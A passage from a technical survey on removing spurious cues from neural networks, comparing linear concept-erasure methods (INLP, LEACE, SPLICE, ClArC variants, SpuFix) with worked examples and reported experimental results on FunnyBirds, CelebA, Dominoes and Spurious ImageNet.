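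Stopping early isn't a reliable defence. With 80% agreement on the synthetic data, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, the removal had made the classifier depend on sentence length, the feature being removed. Changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length.

Adversarial removal, the family of methods behind the weightlifter picture, has a related problem. Kumar and colleagues show that the adversary can fail to detect a concept that is still partly present in the representation, and that what remains can give the main classifier a wider margin than a clean representation would. In their experiments, adversarial removal reduced but did not eliminate the classifier's dependence on negation words in MultiNLI. It did not significantly reduce dependence on the unwanted concept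 in the two Twitter datasets. On the synthetic data, it introduced a dependence on sentence length that the classifier from ordinary training did not show.

The proofs apply to images as well as text because they concern only lists of numbers, so a CAV taken from an image classifier's weights has the same weakness. Complete collapse is less of a concern, because P-ClArC projects once per cue rather than dozens of times. The pattern CAV does better in the constructed example. The two hurdle photographs average (0, 2) and the other two average (0, −2), so the difference points exactly along the hurdle axis. This works only because horses are equally common in both pairs.

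### What linear erasure guarantees

INLP repeats its projections because it has no direct test for whether the concept is gone. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that removes the concept in one step. The formula is based on a property called linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the corrected activations. This holds exactly when the covariance between the corrected activations and the concept label is zero. For a concept that is either present or absent, that means the images with it and the images without it have the same average corrected activations.

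Many corrections satisfy this condition. P-ClArC with a pattern CAV does, at the layer where it acts and for the kind of data that supplied the averages. LEACE picks the correction that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept it comes down to

r(x) = x − v · fᵀ(x − μ) / fᵀv

where x is the image's activations, μ their average, v the difference of the two class averages, and f = Σ⁻¹v, with Σ now the covariance matrix of the activations. Unlike P-ClArC, LEACE uses two directions. It measures the cue along f, which is the direction of the best linear predictor of the cue, and subtracts along v. In the terms of the previous section, it measures with the filter and subtracts the pattern.

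The guarantee is only that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on the usual training losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the averages are equal, some linear scores can still rank pairs of examples better than chance. It also notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, while INLP may remove far more. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. If a cue pushes an activation up in half of the images and down in the other half, the average stays the same, but a later layer that responds to the size of the activation can still detect the cue. This matters for image networks because several nonlinear layers usually follow a correction in a middle layer.

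The guarantee also doesn't ensure that information about the class survives. Suppose the activations are again (horse, hurdle), each number is either 1 or −1, and the two match in 90% of the photographs. This example involves no likeness or entanglement. But the difference of averages is proportional to (0.8, 1), because hurdle photographs mostly show horses. Any correction that removes only this direction leaves a single number, horse − 0.8 × hurdle, which is 1.8 for a horse without a hurdle and only 0.2 for a horse with one. The sign is still right, but a little noise would be enough to flip the 0.2.

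### Keeping the task

One response is to estimate the cue and the class together, so that the cue's direction doesn't include parts of the class. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, look for two orthogonal subspaces, one for the cue and one for the task, and remove only the first. In one experiment, when they raised the strength of the link between cue and label from 0.5 to 0.9, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.8% to 68.4% under standard training, but only from 81.5% to 80.3% with joint subspace estimation.

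That is a good result, but the method gives up linear guardedness. So does R-ClArC, according to Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, who wanted to have both. Their method, SPLICE, is the correction P that changes the activations least subject to two conditions:

- P · Cov(x, cue) = 0, which is linear guardedness.
- P · Cov(x, task) = Cov(x, task), so the activations keep their covariance with the task label.

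Later work, including *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), calls the method SPLINCE. The two conditions are compatible only if the covariances share no direction, since no correction can both delete a direction and keep it. With one yes-or-no cue and one yes-or-no task, this means the two covariance vectors must not be parallel.

SPLICE and LEACE delete the same directions, so SPLICE preserves no more linear information than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove that all corrections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if one retrains a linear last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice between SPLICE and LEACE therefore matters only if the last layer is left unchanged or retrained with a penalty.

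The 90% example shows what SPLICE does instead:

| Photograph | Before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse at a hurdle | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Horse, no hurdle | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Hurdle, no horse | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−5, −4) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.56, −0.44) |

Both corrections keep only the number horse − 0.8 × hurdle. SPLICE scales it up to restore the average "horse" value of horse photographs to 1. It does this partly by raising the value for the rare horses without hurdles to 5, and a frozen model head may not have been trained on any image with that value.

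On real data, this stretching often helps. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to recognise professors from short biographies and then removed gender. When profession and gender matched in 90% of the training examples, LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the covariance with profession. SPLICE kept all of it by design. SPLICE also had better average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the correlation was strong. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where the link with gender is probably weaker, the methods were statistically indistinguishable after retraining.

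The SPLICE paper describes an attempt to remove gender stereotypes about professions from the language model Llama 2 7B while keeping factual gender information, as in "waitress". Each one-unit increase in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and after SPLICE by 0.79. For the factual score, SPLICE raised the multiplier from 15.71 to 24.27, while LEACE lowered it to 12.14. So preserving the covariance doesn't mean preserving the model's behaviour. SPLICE also did worse on a pronoun task when applied to more layers, and the paper gives no theory of when it should beat LEACE.

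They tested images only in a demonstration on the raw pixels of 10,000 small greyscale CelebA photographs, where they removed "smiling" and kept "wears glasses". The two labels matched in 90% of the photographs. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without, which is the same exaggeration as in the table. They didn't measure a classifier's accuracy on these photographs.

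### What likeness adds to correlation

None of these proofs requires the cue to look like the class. Kumar and colleagues assume that the cue and the class have separate coordinates, and Khani and Liang's result holds even when the cue and the target depend on different features. The harm comes from correlation in the data, directions the training data never covered, or both. So a drop in accuracy after removing a feature isn't by itself evidence that the cue looks like the class.

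Balancing the data partly solves the problem when a cue is correlated with the class, but not when it looks like the class. In the 90% example, one could compute the averages from photographs in which horses are equally common with and without hurdles. The difference of averages would then be (0, 1), and projecting it out would leave the horse number unchanged. A striped hurdle, however, adds stripes to each picture it appears in, so the difference of averages still contains stripes even if hurdles appear equally often beside horses and zebras. In the earlier example, P-ClArC would still remove 1 − 0.64, or 36%, of the stripes from a clean zebra.

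LEACE can handle that example. If horses and zebras are equally common with and without hurdles in the data set, the best linear predictor of the hurdle gives no weight to stripes. LEACE then makes the correction worked out by hand in the previous section, apart from a constant shift of all images, and zebras keep their stripes with or without a hurdle. Linear removal can therefore work on a cue that resembles the true class, if the data are balanced and the cue has some reliable feature of its own.

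SPLICE's two conditions contradict each other if the hurdle changes only the stripes activation and stripes are also the only difference between a zebra and a horse. The covariance with "hurdle" is then parallel to the covariance with "zebra", even if the two labels are independent. Linear guardedness requires deleting the stripes, which removes everything that distinguishes the two animals. When the only problem is correlation between the cue and the class, the conditions conflict only if the two always occur together.

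If zebras also differ in a second activation, such as one for an upright mane, the conditions are compatible again. If the two differences are equally large, SPLICE replaces the stripe activation with a value computed from the mane activation. The existing model head still receives a stripe activation, but that activation no longer indicates stripes for a zebra whose mane is outside the image.

All of this assumes that the network represents both the spurious cue and the true class linearly at the layer being corrected. A hurdle's stripes are straight and painted on a pole, while a zebra's curve around its body, so a network could tell them apart by their arrangement even if one layer gives both the same "stripes" activation. But a linear correction at that layer can use this difference only if another activation there encodes it.

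## Experiments with planted cues

When researchers insert the cue themselves, they know which images contain it and can make the same picture with and without it. They can then measure how much a correction damages a trained network, which the proofs do not establish. Some of the greatest damage occurs when the cue looks nothing like the class.

### A green box next to a bird

Bareeva and colleagues ran their controlled tests on FunnyBirds, a framework that assembles computer-generated birds from five interchangeable parts, such as beaks and eyes, and places them in scenes with random background objects. Their first dataset had two classes with 5,000 birds each. They put a green box into 33% of the class 0 pictures and relabelled those pictures as class 1. To fit the changed labels, a network must either treat the box as evidence for class 1 or memorise the pictures.

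They trained three standard image networks, ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and applied P-ClArC after the last convolutional layer, the last to record where in the picture a feature appears. They also tested R-ClArC, which corrects only some of the images. The class condition selected images that the network predicted as class 1, and the cue condition selected images in which a separate detector found the box. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean birds, then on birds with the box.

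| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% / 12.1% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| P-ClArC | 40.1% / 100% | 59.9% / 0% | 91.6% / 3.0% |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 40.1% / 100% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| R-ClArC, cue condition | 97.6% / 97.0% | 95.2% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 3.0% |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 97.6% / 97.0% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |

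ResNet18's 40.1% is worse than guessing between two classes, apparently because P-ClArC left the network labeling every bird class 0. VGG16 apparently labeled every bird class 1. The test set has 100 birds of each class, and the percentages fit a split in which 33 of the class 0 birds have the box, leaving 67 clean birds of class 0 and 100 of class 1. Labeling every clean bird class 0 would get 67 out of 167 right, which is 40.1%. Labeling them all class 1 would get 100 out of 167 right, which is 59.9%, the figure for VGG16. The published F1 scores, which give both classes equal weight, also fit this explanation.

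This also explains ResNet18's 100% accuracy on birds with the box. Those test birds all belong to class 0, so a network that always predicts class 0 classifies every one correctly.

The class condition fails in ResNet18 for the same reason. It applies the correction only to birds that the network assigns to class 1. The correction turns all of these predictions into class 0, so the clean class 1 birds are misclassified, just as they are under P-ClArC. In VGG16 the correction pushes birds towards class 1, and the class condition applies it only to birds already predicted as class 1, so no prediction changes. Clean accuracy returns to 98.8%, but accuracy on birds with the box also returns to the uncorrected 27.3%, so the network still relies on the box.

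Only ResNet18 with the cue condition did well on both kinds of picture, and adding the class condition made no difference. The box detector was right on 94.1% of held-out images, so most clean birds did not receive the correction. This success is hard to interpret because the test apparently had no class 1 birds with a box. The corrected network may now recognise the bird next to the box, or it may have switched to treating the box as a sign of class 0. A test with boxes in pictures of both classes would show which.

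Bareeva and colleagues also measured how much of each prediction's heatmap fell on the box. In VGG16, P-ClArC reduced that share from 22.7% to 11.8%, while accuracy on birds with the box fell from 27.3% to 0%. A smaller share of the heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked.

### Why clean birds activate the box direction

P-ClArC assumes that clean images all have about the same position along the cue's direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested this by plotting a histogram of positions along the box CAV in ResNet18 for 500 random clean bird images and all the bird images with a box. The clean images were widely spread, rather than forming the narrow spike expected under the assumption, and those of class 1 lay noticeably towards the box end.

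The correction moves every bird to the position of the average cue-free image. The cue-free images were 1,000 birds of class 0, so class 1 birds end up where class 0 birds normally are. This removes a difference that the model head was using to tell the classes apart, and many class 1 birds cross the decision boundary.

This doesn't explain the result for VGG16, where the same procedure apparently made the model classify every bird as class 1. A badly estimated CAV doesn't obviously explain it either, since the cosine similarity between the CAV and the actual movement of the activations was 0.779 in VGG16, not far below ResNet18's 0.824. EfficientNet-B0 had the highest similarity of the three, at 0.859, but its P-ClArC correction failed to reduce the effect of the box.

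The green box doesn't look like a class 1 bird, and it never appears next to one in the training pictures because the researchers added it only to pictures of class 0 birds. They computed the CAV from pairs of class 0 birds with and without the box, so class 1 features can't have entered it through the choice of examples. But the box shares a label with the class 1 birds, so training rewards the network for giving both a high class 1 score. An easy way to do that is to move their activations in a similar direction shortly before the model head. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the histogram. If it is right, a cue that the network relies on heavily would be especially hard to remove safely.

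### Ten background objects

The second FunnyBirds dataset had ten classes of 1,000 birds each. Half of the class 0 pictures contained between one and ten special background objects, which never appeared with other classes. To encourage the network to use these objects, Bareeva and colleagues made classes 0 to 3 differ only in the beak. They also kept the total number of background objects similar in pictures with and without the special ones, so that the number alone would not reveal the class.

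P-ClArC now removed ten directions at once. The class condition was that the model predicted class 0. Each table cell again shows accuracy on clean birds, then on birds with the cue.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% / 100% | 91.8% / 97.0% | 86.6% / 97.0% |
| P-ClArC | 3.6% / 100% | 4.6% / 100% | 10.7% / 0% |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 93.3% / 100% | 91.8% / 97.0% | 83.4% / 0% |
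| R-ClArC, cue condition | 92.6% / 100% | 87.6% / 100% | 82.9% / 1.5% |
| R-ClArC, both conditions | 93.3% / 100% | 91.8% / 97.0% | 83.4% / 1.5% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, so ResNet18's 3.6% again suggests that it gives every image the same label. The score is consistent with labeling every bird class 0, because many class 0 test birds have the special objects and clean ones are rare. EfficientNet-B0's scores are consistent with always predicting one of the other nine classes.

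Either R-ClArC condition restores most or all of the lost clean accuracy. But in ResNet18 and VGG16, the class condition gives exactly the same accuracy as no correction, both on clean birds and on birds with the objects. If the correction pushes birds towards class 0 and applies only to birds already predicted as class 0, it can't change any predictions. The heatmaps still shifted a little, with the share on the objects falling from 5.2% to 3.8% in ResNet18.

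In EfficientNet-B0, every version of the correction reduced accuracy on birds with the objects, the pictures it was meant for, from 97.0% to between 0% and 1.5%. The class condition reduced accuracy on clean birds by only 3.2 points, but that is about the drop one would expect if the network now got every clean class 0 bird wrong.

Removing the cue also can't bring much benefit on this dataset. The special objects appear only with class 0 in the test set too, so a network that relies on them is almost always right.

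The CAVs in EfficientNet-B0 overlapped strongly with the directions of the bird classes. One object appeared only in class 0, so it makes sense that its CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with that class's mean direction. But its similarity was 0.90 with class 2 and −0.80 with class 4. Positive and negative similarities do equal damage because the loss depends on the square. Removing this one direction would leave 19% of the squared length of the class 2 direction and 36% of that of the class 4 direction, and the correction removed nine other directions as well. Classes 0 and 2 differ only in the beak, which may explain part of the overlap. But classes 1 and 3 share just as much with class 0, and their similarities with the same CAV were −0.27 and −0.44.

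### Forcing the directions apart

Correcting fewer images leaves the overlap in place. Erogullari and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap itself by changing how they compute the CAVs, without retraining the network. They fit the CAVs of all labelled concepts together and minimise

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well each CAV accounts for the activations, as in an ordinary pattern CAV. Each row of C is one CAV, so if the CAVs have length one, the entries of CCᵀ are their pairwise cosine similarities. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term therefore sums the squared similarities between different concepts. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 contributes 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, because it appears twice in the matrix, and a pair at right angles contributes nothing.

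The number α sets the strength of the penalty. A second weight, β, can be given to selected pairs. In the timestamp test β was 100, and because β is squared, a selected pair counts 10,000 times as much as an unselected one.

The penalty addresses overlaps between concept directions. In CelebA, the ordinary CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" had similar directions, as did those for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". Erogullari and colleagues showed the effect of such overlap using an image generator that encodes a face as a list of numbers and redraws it. Adding the ordinary "necktie" direction to a face produced a necktie but also tended to produce a moustache and glasses. The orthogonalised direction produced the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. The researchers compared a few faces by eye and did not measure the difference.

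In the timestamp test, the orthogonalised CAV avoided the large loss of clean accuracy that the ordinary CAV had caused, and the network also did well on stamped images. In the heatmaps, the ordinary CAV highlighted both the stamp and the white box that often accompanied it, while the orthogonalised CAV highlighted mainly the stamp.

The penalty protects only labelled concepts. CelebA has labels for 40 facial attributes, including blond hair, the class the network was predicting, so the method could push the timestamp direction away from the class itself. A similar constraint between the green box and class 1 might have helped ResNet18, but neither group tried it.

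Moving a CAV can also make it worse at picking out its own concept. Erogullari and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the CAV than a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. On average, AUROC fell only slightly while the CAVs became almost perfectly orthogonal, and weak penalties raised it a little. Very strong penalties made it drop sharply because the method then produced orthogonal directions that no longer matched their concepts. For VGG16 on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well.

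The average hides differences between concepts. In VGG16, detection of "pale skin" improved the most, detection of "black hair" hardly changed, and detection of "young" worsened the most. Erogullari and colleagues describe this as a redistribution, in which some concepts lose part of their ability to classify as others become more distinct. A plausible reason is that some concepts consist mostly of what they share with others. A network may recognise youth largely through hair colour, skin and make-up, which have their own CAVs. Making the "young" direction orthogonal to all of those would then remove most of what it uses to detect youth. The striped hurdle had the same problem, since its orthogonalised direction no longer contained its stripes.

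### Digits stacked on photographs

The isolation methods leave the cue in the representation and try to give it no weight. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, tested how well that works when a network's features respond to both the cue and the class. They used the Dominoes dataset, in which each picture has a handwritten digit above a small photograph of one of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10. The label is the kind of object, and each kind appears with its own digit in about 95% of the training pictures.

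Because the two halves are separate, either one can be swapped for the same half of another picture. Chew and Wang measured how much the network's output changes when only the object is swapped, E_core, and when only the digit is swapped, E_spurious. Their Core Effect Percentage is the average over pictures of

E_core / (E_core + E_spurious) × 100%

A value of 100% means the output depends only on the object, and 0% means it depends only on the digit. For a single feature in the network, a value near 50% means the feature responds to both, which is the paper's definition of entanglement.

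| Training | Core Effect Percentage of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, digits unrelated to objects | 95.6% |
| Ordinary, digits linked to objects | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.6% |
| The same, with an extra layer before the output | 83.0% |
| The same, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2% |

Last-layer retraining, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, closed slightly less than half the gap between the first and second rows. Most of the new last layer's input features responded to both the digit and the object.

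Chew and Wang traced this mixing to one step in the network. The last convolutional layer of their ResNet18 produces 512 feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly one feature responds at each place in the picture. Whole maps scored around 50%, so they responded to both digits and objects. But individual places within a map mostly scored close to 0% or 100%, so the same feature was responding to the digit in some places and the object in others.

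The next step, global average pooling, replaces each map with the average of its values. Suppose a map has two places, one for the digit and one for the object. One picture gives (4, 2) and another gives (2, 4). Both average to 3, so the last layer receives the same value whether the strong response was to the digit or to the object.

Deep Attention Reweighting replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using a small added module to compute the weights for each picture. With weights (0, 1), the two maps above give 2 and 4, which keeps the object's response and removes the digit's. Chew and Wang leave the original feature extractor unchanged and train only this module and the last layer, on 1,000 balanced pictures. When they trained the same module to predict the digit instead, the score fell to 6.1%. So the feature maps contained both kinds of information, and the two could still be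 separated.

The attention module's gain doesn't seem to come from having more weights to train. Retraining the last convolutional layer adjusts far more weights, but it raised the score to only 85.7%.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. Chew and Wang report accuracy averaged over all test pictures in which the cue and the class don't match, which is a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy.

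| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Deep Attention Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

On Dominoes, the Core Effect Percentage was almost 14 points higher than with last-layer retraining, and accuracy was 3.4 points higher. A network can stop using the digit and still be poor at recognising the object. The networks in this comparison started from random weights, so their original features probably limited accuracy.

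The method needs the cue and the class to appear in different places. Chew and Wang also tested it on coloured digits, where the colour is the cue and the shape is the class. Every coloured pixel is part of both the cue and the class, and the method did about as well as last-layer retraining.

A cue that looks like the class could make the method fail even if it appears elsewhere in the picture. The attention module receives no information about position, so its weights depend on the activations. If a patch of hurdle and a patch of zebra produce the same activations, each set of weights must treat them the same, however far apart they are. The method could still separate them if the activations also contained information about the pole or the animal around the stripes. Dominoes doesn't test this, because digits and photographs of objects look very different.

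### When the mismatched images are scarce

Last-layer retraining and Deep Attention Reweighting had 1,000 balanced pictures available. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five correction methods with far fewer balanced pictures. Most of its tests used 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, and in one version the cue matched the class in 98% of them. Each mismatched group then had only eight training pictures, so a balanced set drawn from the training data could contain at most 32 pictures, eight for each of the four groups.

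The study included P-ClArC and last-layer retraining but not R-ClArC, which was too recent. Methods that start from an explanation of what the network is using mostly outperformed last-layer retraining and Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors.

The most consistent improvement came from Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds training pictures. An image generator changes a picture just enough to alter the network's prediction. A teacher, either a person or a reliable model, then judges whether the true class has changed. If a smiling face has only lost its watermark, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label, which adds to the group of smiling faces without a watermark. The method doesn't need to find a direction that contains only the cue, but the generator must change the cue without changing the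 class. Its success is some evidence for changing the data when features are hard to separate, though the study did not directly test whether this is why the method worked.

Most of the other methods require labels for which pictures contain the cue. Adding these by hand is often impractical, and the automatic alternative, grouping similar heatmaps, worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because with two validation pictures in a mismatched group, one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 points. This also affects P-ClArC, which depends on a good choice of layer.

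### Likeness remains untested

In both the FunnyBirds experiments and the timestamp test, the cue's representation is entangled with the class's even though the cue doesn't look like the class. The results are strong evidence that overlap between representations can make feature removal destructive, but they don't measure how much worse the damage gets when the cue shares stripes or colours with the class.

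CelebA's natural attributes can't separate the two causes either. Beards and moustaches have similar CAVs, but they look alike and tend to appear on the same faces. Erogullari and colleagues built a cleaner case of correlation by giving 70% of birds with a particular beak a matching tail, but they didn't vary how similar the two parts looked or how strongly they were linked.

In one dataset from the reproducibility study, the cue is more like the class. Each image shows a small red square on a plain background. The class is the brightness of the square, dark or bright, and the cue is the brightness of the background. The study used the same 98% correlation between cue and class for watermarks on faces and stain colours in tissue samples, but those datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of this likeness.

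Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs, one for each class, and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then trained new classifiers on the fixed outputs of seven feature extractors and tested them on pictures whose texture belonged to a different class. When the texture had matched the object in only 10% of training pictures, the chance rate, the classifiers named the right object in 56.9% of test pictures. When the texture had always matched, they named the right object in 11.4% and the texture's class in 85.5%.

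Park and colleagues also varied the strength of the overlay from 15% to 50%, and the order of the results stayed the same. But a stronger overlay makes a texture more visible without making it look more like the object. None of the studies discussed here varies how much the cue looks like the object while holding the correlation fixed.

Their benchmark could be adapted to test this. One network would be trained on photographs in which tabby-like stripes are overlaid on cats, and another on photographs in which the same stripes are overlaid on ships. The overlay would be equally strong in both sets and would appear with its class equally often. Removing the stripe direction from both networks and testing them on photographs without the overlay would show how much more accuracy the first loses on cats than the second loses on ships. The second network's accuracy on cats would be just as informative,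 because the stripes resemble cats but were never paired with them, as the hurdle resembles the zebra.

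## Ordinary photographs: water jets, bird feeders and printed boxes

With a planted cue, researchers know what to look for. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, and nobody has a complete list of the cues in them. So researchers first have to find the cues a network relies on, and their search method affects which kinds of cue they find.

### Finding cues class by class

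In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes with a method they call neural PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Only some hummingbird photographs contain a bird feeder, so feeders should show up as one of the ways those photographs differ.

Let c(x) be the list of terms in the weighted sum that gives the class score for an image x, so that each entry is one unit's contribution, and let c̄ be the average of these lists over the training images of the class. PCA then gives directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles to each other. The contribution of component l to the class score is

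αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × vₗᵀ(c(x) − c̄)

and the full score is the sum of all these contributions plus a constant.

Suppose there are two units, and an image's contributions exceed the class average by (2, 1). Let the directions be (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The image lies 2.2 along the first and 0.4 along the second, and the entries of the two directions sum to 1.4 and −0.2. The components therefore contribute 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08 and 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08, which add up to 3, the image's total excess over the class average (2 + 1).

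To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels, within a limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. For one hummingbird component, this produced a picture of a feeder without a bird. The technique needs an adversarially trained network, which is trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the result looks like noise.

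For each class they took the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose generated pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The generated picture mainly shows an object that doesn't belong to the class.
- The five training images with the highest αₗ all show that object.
- The heatmaps lie mostly outside the class object.

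This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

These conditions favour cues that are easy to separate from the class. If a component responds to both a cue and a similar-looking core feature, its generated picture will probably show both, and the researcher may not mark it. A cue printed on the object is likely to fail the third condition. So the 322 components are good evidence that networks rely on unplanned cues, but they probably underrepresent cases where the cue looks like the class.

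### The feeder and the water jet

Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful if it can make a model predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. They distinguish two types of harmful cue.

In the first, which they call "spurious class extension", the network applies a class to pictures that don't belong to it. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Networks trained on them label pictures of feeders "hummingbird" even when there is no bird. They likewise label graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the test set rarely contains a feeder without a hummingbird.

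The second type is a "spurious shared feature", which appears with two classes but more often with one of them. Water jets, for example, appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains. More of the fireboat photographs have them, so the network associates jets with fireboats and misclassifies many fountains as fireboats.

The feeder belongs to both types. Parts of it imitate flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees, and the networks labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird". When Neuhaus and colleagues searched a separate collection of nine million photographs for the feeder component, many of the results were red flowers. The feeder is therefore an unplanned cue that does look like something else, although it looks like a flower rather than a hummingbird.

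It is less clear that a water jet is spurious for a fountain. Neuhaus and colleagues define a correlated feature as one that appears with some members of a class and also with some things outside it, without implying the class. Water jets fit this definition for fountains, but so do stripes for zebras, since plenty of striped things aren't zebras. The definition alone can't separate core features from spurious ones, so in practice the researcher who marks the components decides which are which.

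Singla and Feizi (2021) ran into a similar problem when they asked crowd workers to label features in *Salient ImageNet*. They first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label, but workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. Singla and Feizi switched to asking whether the attribute was part of the object.

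The two definitions give different classifications for the fountain's water jet. Under the first, the jet is spurious because a fountain with the water turned off is still a fountain. Under the second, it is arguably core because most people would count the water as part of a working fountain. The second classification seems more useful for deciding what to remove, because it makes the jet, like flowers, core for one class and spurious for another.

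### A test with only the cue in the picture

Neuhaus and colleagues built the Spurious ImageNet dataset to measure how much classifiers rely on these cues. It covers 100 classes, with one cue and 75 photographs for each. Two people confirmed that every photograph shows the cue but not the class object.

For each class, the test compares these photographs with ordinary ImageNet test images of the class. The score is again the AUROC, which Neuhaus and colleagues call AUC, and here it measures how often an image of the class gets a higher class probability than an image with only the cue. A network that ignores the cue should score 1. The adversarially trained ResNet50 they used for the search averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. It scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually gave a higher flagpole probability to a flag without a pole than to an actual flagpole.

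Newer and larger networks do better on average. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, scored 0.850 when trained on ImageNet alone. The same design scored 0.917 when trained first on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes, and then on ImageNet. Some of the cues, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, have their own classes in the larger set, so training rewards the network for distinguishing them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas.

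But a network can have a high AUC and still make many wrong predictions, because AUC only compares the two sets of pictures with each other. One ConvNeXt-L network, also trained on the larger set first, had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", whose cue is handwriting, yet it labelled roughly three quarters of the handwriting pictures "quill" (Neuhaus and colleagues give 71% in one place and 76% in another). For "puck", they report an AUC of 0.69, and the network labelled all the cue-only pictures "puck". A puck is tiny or invisible in most photographs of ice hockey, and they conclude that the network never learned to recognise one.

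The dataset can't be used to estimate how often networks make such mistakes in general, because Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it. This selection may also put those four networks at a disadvantage in comparisons with other networks.

### Subtracting the cue from one class

The correction, SpuFix, follows directly from the decomposition of the class score. If S is the set of components marked as spurious for a class, the corrected score is

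f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0), summed over the components in S

This removes whatever the cue adds to the score beyond the class average. It doesn't change negative contributions, the activations or the other class scores. In the example above, marking the first component as spurious would lower the class score by 3.08.

On the adversarially trained ResNet50, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved the AUC for 95 of the 100 classes. For "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819, and for "bookshop", whose cue is a shopfront, from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues regard this drop as partly a good sign, because several of the new errors are on pictures where the object isn't visible and the model had been right only because of the cue.

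There is some circularity here. They selected the test photographs by αₗ, which is also what SpuFix subtracts. So they collected ten more cue-only pictures for each of three classes without using the network at all:

| Class and cue | Pictures assigned to the class before | After SpuFix | Mean class probability before | After SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, bird feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
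| Gondola, buildings by a canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole, US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Thirty pictures are few, but the effect is large and the circularity doesn't explain it.

To apply SpuFix to another network, they look for the direction in its contributions that varies most closely with αₗ across the training images of the class. This needs no retraining and no new labels, but the benefit is much smaller:

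| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet only | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, ImageNet-21k first | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| EVA-G, larger collections first | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

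The newer networks have less room to improve because they start with a higher AUC. The transferred direction may also match the cue less well. The comparison includes designs published up to early 2023.

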